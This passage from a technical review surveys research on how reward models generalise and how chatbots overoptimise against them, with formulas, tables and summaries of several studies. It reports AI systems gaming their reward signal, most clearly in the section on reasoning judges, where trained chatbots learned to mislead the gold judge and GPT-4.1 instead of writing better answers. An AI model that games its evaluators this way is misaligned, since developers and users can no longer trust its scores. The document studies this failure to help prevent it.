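The base model wasn't too weak for these tests, since a few hundred suitable examples were enough for high accuracy (last column). Some of that accuracy may come from skills learned during fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues found can teach simple skills from scratch. The problem was that the original labels fit several criteria at once. In a pair about US history, the chosen answer follows the instruction, but it is also true, helpful and similar to what people write online, so the model can't learn from the label which of these matters. Trained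 on the US history labels, the reward model seems to have learned something close to "helpful", and it preferred the helpful answer in seven out of eight cases where the user had asked for the opposite.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models favour personas that resemble internet text over following instructions. Part of their evidence is a simple rule that needs no labels and chooses the answer with the higher average log probability per token under the base model:

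$$L(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Across the 69 shifts, the reward model tended to do well where this rule did well (a correlation of 0.7), and it often made the same mistakes. It agreed with the rule on 70% of test pairs and with the correct answer on 66%.

The reason is less clear. The researchers suggest that the reward model may have learned to prefer probable text as a shortcut, because that rule picks the right answer in most of the training pairs. If so, the model should have followed the rule more closely when the rule fitted its training pairs better, but the correlation was only 0.2. They also suggest that fine-tuning picks up features more easily when they are common in pretraining text, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

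Increasing model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the shifts without traps but not, on average, on those with traps. Training on a few examples from the test's own source often did help. In one of the sycophancy tests, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with such examples turned a failure into a success.

Reliance on length was harder to correct. In one shift, the chosen answer was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. The reward model kept choosing the shorter answer even when a tenth of the training pairs contradicted that rule. The researchers suspect that it memorised those pairs instead of unlearning the rule.

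To compare training methods, Clymer and colleagues used 15 of the hardest shifts and a measure that adjusts for what the base model could do:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

*S* is the reward model's accuracy, *Z* is the accuracy of the rule about probable text, and *T* is the accuracy after training on the same kind of pair as the test uses. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%, and full success would have been about 48%. The best method reached 12% without retraining the model. It averages the difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad answers, then checks whether a new pair differs in the same direction.

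On the length shift, this method scored 63%, far above ordinary fine-tuning's 0% but only 11 points above random guessing's 52%. Guessing can only score that much if *Z* is close to zero, so fine-tuning must have got nearly every pair wrong, and this method must have got only about 60% right. On 6 of the 15 shifts, even the best method did little or no better than chance.

LLaMA-30B is an old model and 650 examples is a tiny training set, so these accuracies are weak evidence about current reward models. But the problem of labels that fit several rules doesn't depend on the model's age.

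### Same labels, same base model, different results

On familiar pairs, it made little difference whether Vicuna wrote a verdict or output a score. On unfamiliar pairs it can matter a great deal. The *Think-J* experiments include two models that learned from the same HelpSteer2 preference pairs in different ways, with these scores on RewardBench:

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
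|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| To write a verdict only | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| To output a score (Bradley-Terry) | 83.9 | 77.3 |

The score was 29 points better with Llama and 6 points worse with Qwen, so neither form was reliably better. Llama's 54.6 is so low that the training run may have gone wrong.

Razin and colleagues give a fuller explanation for a different pair of designs. An explicit reward model reads its score from the hidden vector with a linear head, and an implicit one, as in DPO, takes it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their argument follows one training step and asks how it changes the score of an answer that wasn't in the training data. They simplify by assuming that the hidden vectors stay fixed. For the explicit model, the change is then proportional to

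$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model learns that "Yes" is better than "No", and that the hidden vectors are (1, 0) after "Yes" and (−1, 0) after "No". If the vectors are (0.9, 0.2) after "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.3) after "Nope", the score for "Sure" rises in proportion to 1.8 and the score for "Nope" falls in proportion to 1.6. The preference carries over to "Sure", which wasn't in the training pair, because the base model already represents it as similar to "Yes".

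The implicit model can't generalise in this way. Its output layer has a separate list of weights for each token, and the training step changes only the lists for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Nope" both shift by the same amount, because all the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the gap between them doesn't change. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers under these assumptions, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long it trains. With longer answers, accuracy can be worse than chance. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would have fitted in the same place, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer can lose reward.

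The researchers tested this without the simplifying assumption, using prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

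In a more realistic experiment, they trained both kinds on six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, or a dataset of maths solutions. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
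| | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Maths from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | General requests and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models' scores fell less when the wording changed, as the argument implies. They still lost almost nine points when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Some of that loss may have occurred because translation blurred the difference between two answers, but some probably occurred because explicit models rely on wording too.

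The implicit models did ten points better when they moved from general requests to maths and code, which the researchers don't explain. Two of the three maths and code test sets come from RewardBench, where a model can sometimes pick the right maths solution by recognising who or what wrote it, so the lead may not come from better checking of the maths.

The last row is a reason for caution about the more encouraging GENIES results. LLaMA-30B generalized from programming to history, but these newer models scored near-perfectly on maths and at about chance level on everything else. Much of the difference may be because many GENIES pairs contrast a good answer with a deliberately bad one, whereas UltraFeedback's answers are often closer in quality.

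Razin and colleagues also show that implicit models, which both write and score answers, can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. This rules out the popular explanation that implicit models are weak because they must learn to produce correct answers first. A model can separate right from wrong answers by a margin δ while its probability of producing a right one grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), where β multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio in the implicit reward. If δ/β is 2, a one-in-a-billion chance becomes about seven in a billion. They confirmed this with a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models never produced a valid route, but they recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models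 did.

### Does label training erode what the base model knew?

If an explicit reward model generalises through its hidden vectors, damaging those vectors should reduce its accuracy most on unfamiliar pairs. Ordinary training could damage them because the new head starts with random weights, so early gradients passing through it push the layers below in more or less arbitrary directions.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original output layer next to the new head. Both use the same hidden vectors, and the model trains on two losses together:

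$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second keeps the model able to write text. Its simplest version, which rewards the model for giving the chosen answers a high probability, was also the most reliable of the three they tried. They compared it with ordinary training and with training only a new head on a frozen model. The base model was Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2B.

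| Labels | Training | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen model | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen model | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helped more when there were fewer labels, and it helped more on the two test sets outside the training distribution than on pairs from the training source. Training with the text loss on 40,000 labels beat ordinary training on 400,000 for both of those test sets, but not for pairs from the training source.

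The text loss raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 labels and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. With 40,000 labels, most of the gain came from the reasoning section, which rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing without the text loss raised that section to 79.7, so much of the improvement may come from limiting overconfidence. The text loss also raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained in full on a larger dataset, by 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

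These gains are consistent with erosion, but they don't show that training on labels mainly destroys knowledge. If it did, the frozen model would have done best on unfamiliar pairs, but it did worst. Training the whole model on labels adds something useful. It may add new knowledge, or only convert what the model already represents into a form the head can use.

The text loss could instead help because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers had already made Tulu 3 a much better starting point for a reward model. Applying the text loss to unrelated documents would help separate this explanation from preservation. If the gains were the same, preservation would be the likelier cause.

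In *CompassJudger-2*, when Zhang and colleagues left out the general instruction data, their judge lost some general ability but judged about as well as before. This suggests that a judge model can lose some of its base model's abilities, such as writing, without getting worse at judging, at least on those benchmarks.

Preserving the base model's knowledge can also have a drawback, because the same method may preserve the model's values, as Christian and colleagues' results suggested.

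## What happens when another model is trained against the score?

A reward model can do well on test pairs and still fail when used to train a chatbot, because the training changes the answers it has to score. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Training makes both kinds more common, so the chatbot's answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from and more like the ones it overrates most.

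Suppose a reward model badly overrates one kind of answer, which the chatbot writes once in a thousand tries. A test of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such answers, so the error would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. If a developer instead samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, the sample will include at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, and the developer will probably keep it.

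### Two strengths of search

Best-of-*n* selection samples *n* answers from a chatbot and keeps the one that scores highest. It leaves the chatbot unchanged and can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning is a stronger search because it changes the chatbot itself. Each step builds on the last, so an answer that once had a one-in-a-billion chance can become routine.

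Researchers measure how far the answers have moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the original chatbot and π is the optimised one. For best-of-*n*, researchers usually calculate the divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

Stiennon and colleagues gave an early demonstration of overoptimisation in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train several summarisers against the same reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the original model. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' opinion of them fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively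 correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The reward model was still a better target than a fixed formula. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

### A formula for the decline

Measuring this curve in detail would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

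The gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes the losses that build up as the answers move further from the original chatbot's. Both depend on the reward model and the search method. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table uses made-up values of β, with α fixed at 1. A gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the original chatbot's average.

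| Search | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

Quality peaks at about 147 sampled answers in the first row and about 1,400 in the second, so a modest reduction in β allows much more optimisation before quality starts to fall.

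Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

Random errors in the scores would not normally produce a decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer is then:

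$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, raising the score by 2 raises expected quality by 1. Expected quality rises less than the score does, but it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to reward models failing outside their training distribution.

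### Do larger reward models or more labels delay the decline?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed overoptimisation. With the same 90,000 labels, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same, so size helped only by reducing how much was lost as optimisation went on. Since the labels did not change, the extra robustness must have come from the base model. But all the base models came from the GPT-3 series, so the experiment shows the effect of size, not of better pretraining.

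More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times made no difference, but using four times as many labels helped substantially. Larger models didn't need fewer labels to do much better than chance, although we might expect them to if labels only elicited what the base model already knew. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be an artefact of their setup.

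DPO and related methods show a similar decline in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for the decline under reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Smaller models relied more on length outside their training data, which is consistent with size making a model more robust.

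Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the number of labels more closely. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers and carries no information about the rest, so the labels can only help to pick the best of the answers they cover. The amount of search, *K*, sets a second limit. Together these cap the average gain Δ:

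$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the cap they set from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. More labels therefore justify more optimisation, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each reward model, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest base model, a curve based on the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log *M* and 57.1% for a straight line.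 These fits rule out gains proportional to the number of labels, but they barely distinguish the two logarithmic curves. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

The good fit doesn't confirm the theory's explanation. In the theory, learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any other answer. A reward model that learned this way would be useless on new prompts, but the test prompts were all new, so the reward models must have generalised from the labelled answers. It isn't clear why their gains still followed this curve.

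### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also collect new labels as the chatbot changes, so that the reward model's training data includes its latest answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Each extra round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*.

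Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with very small reward models (70 and 160 million parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation tended to fall from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original chatbot each time was the safest choice, because chatbots that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that the chatbot continues from the previous round, so these results are only a rough check of it.

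### Reward models that agree until someone optimises them

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far the labels determine a reward model's scores. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

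On held-out preference pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one choosing rated its choices higher than reward models from other runs did. Reinforcement learning made the disagreements larger.

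Suppose every labelled summary has between 20 and 40 words, and the longer ones tend to win. One reward model adds a bonus for every extra word, and another adds the same bonus but stops at 40 words. They give identical scores on all the labelled pairs, but the first gives a 200-word summary a much larger bonus. The labels can't be used to tell which model is right, so which one training produces depends on the base model and on chance.

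Neither explanation of accuracy fits this result well. Reward models trained on the same labels should agree if they mainly fit those labels, and we would also expect them to agree if they mainly draw on general understanding, because their base models had nearly identical pretraining. Outside the labelled range, part of the score seems arbitrary. Larger models were more accurate, but the gap between reward models that shared pretraining and those that didn't did not disappear with size.

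Averaging several reward models removes some of these arbitrary differences. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same labels, judged these comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted judge that had not been trained on those labels, they found more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning, so the T5 judge had probably missed some of it.

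Averaging reward models' scores can't remove errors that all the models share. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness against the average score of five reward models, about half its answers became lists. In the labelled data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so a simple imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the change. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

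### Judges that reason

Two studies from 2026 compared judges that reason with judges that only give a verdict or a score, and reached different conclusions. In the first, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on its scores, then used those models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

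Chatbots trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a better result than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion, although the two kinds of judge differed only slightly on a fixed test after fine-tuning.

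When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the chatbots had learned to mislead the gold judge rather than write better answers. The same answers misled GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the second version of Arena-Hard. There, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rising gold score therefore doesn't prove that quality is rising, a weakness of every experiment that uses a model in place of human judges.

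In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported nearly the opposite result for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of held-out votes. They used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with and without reasoning. Each judge then compared pairs of stories from a model being trained with DPO on that judge's verdicts.

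The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, writers trained against judges without reasoning reached a higher peak Elo rating. Their average lead across all eight settings was 126 points, which means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. By the end of training, writers had fallen 130 points from their peak with reasoning judges and 60 points with judges without reasoning.

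More training on the labels could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. A 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better writer. In another experiment, a writer trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. When the same Qwen3 model was prompted to judge without fine-tuning, its writer reached 542 by that step. Fine-tuning had raised the peak but not the final result. We would expect this if part of the judge's extra accuracy applied only to stories like the ones in its training data.

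Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. When judges without reasoning trained a 4-billion-parameter writer, its five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. Size helped less consistently among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

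A larger writer may also stop benefiting from a judge after fewer training steps. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked around step 130 of 460, a medium-sized one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. Gao and colleagues found that chatbots of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results can hold, since a larger writer might reach that divergence in fewer steps.

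The studies' conclusions about reasoning conflict less than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and reinforcement learning without that stage worked much less well. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge produced no reasoning to imitate. In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the gold judge, so they may have shared more of its preferences and weaknesses, a possibility Raychev and colleagues also raise. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they trained the two kinds of judge with different methods.

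Raychev and colleagues checked part of their result with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. This judge preferred the stories from writers trained without reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. Much of the advantage measured by the gold judge may therefore reflect that judge's particular preferences, and without human readers it is hard to know which writers had improved more.
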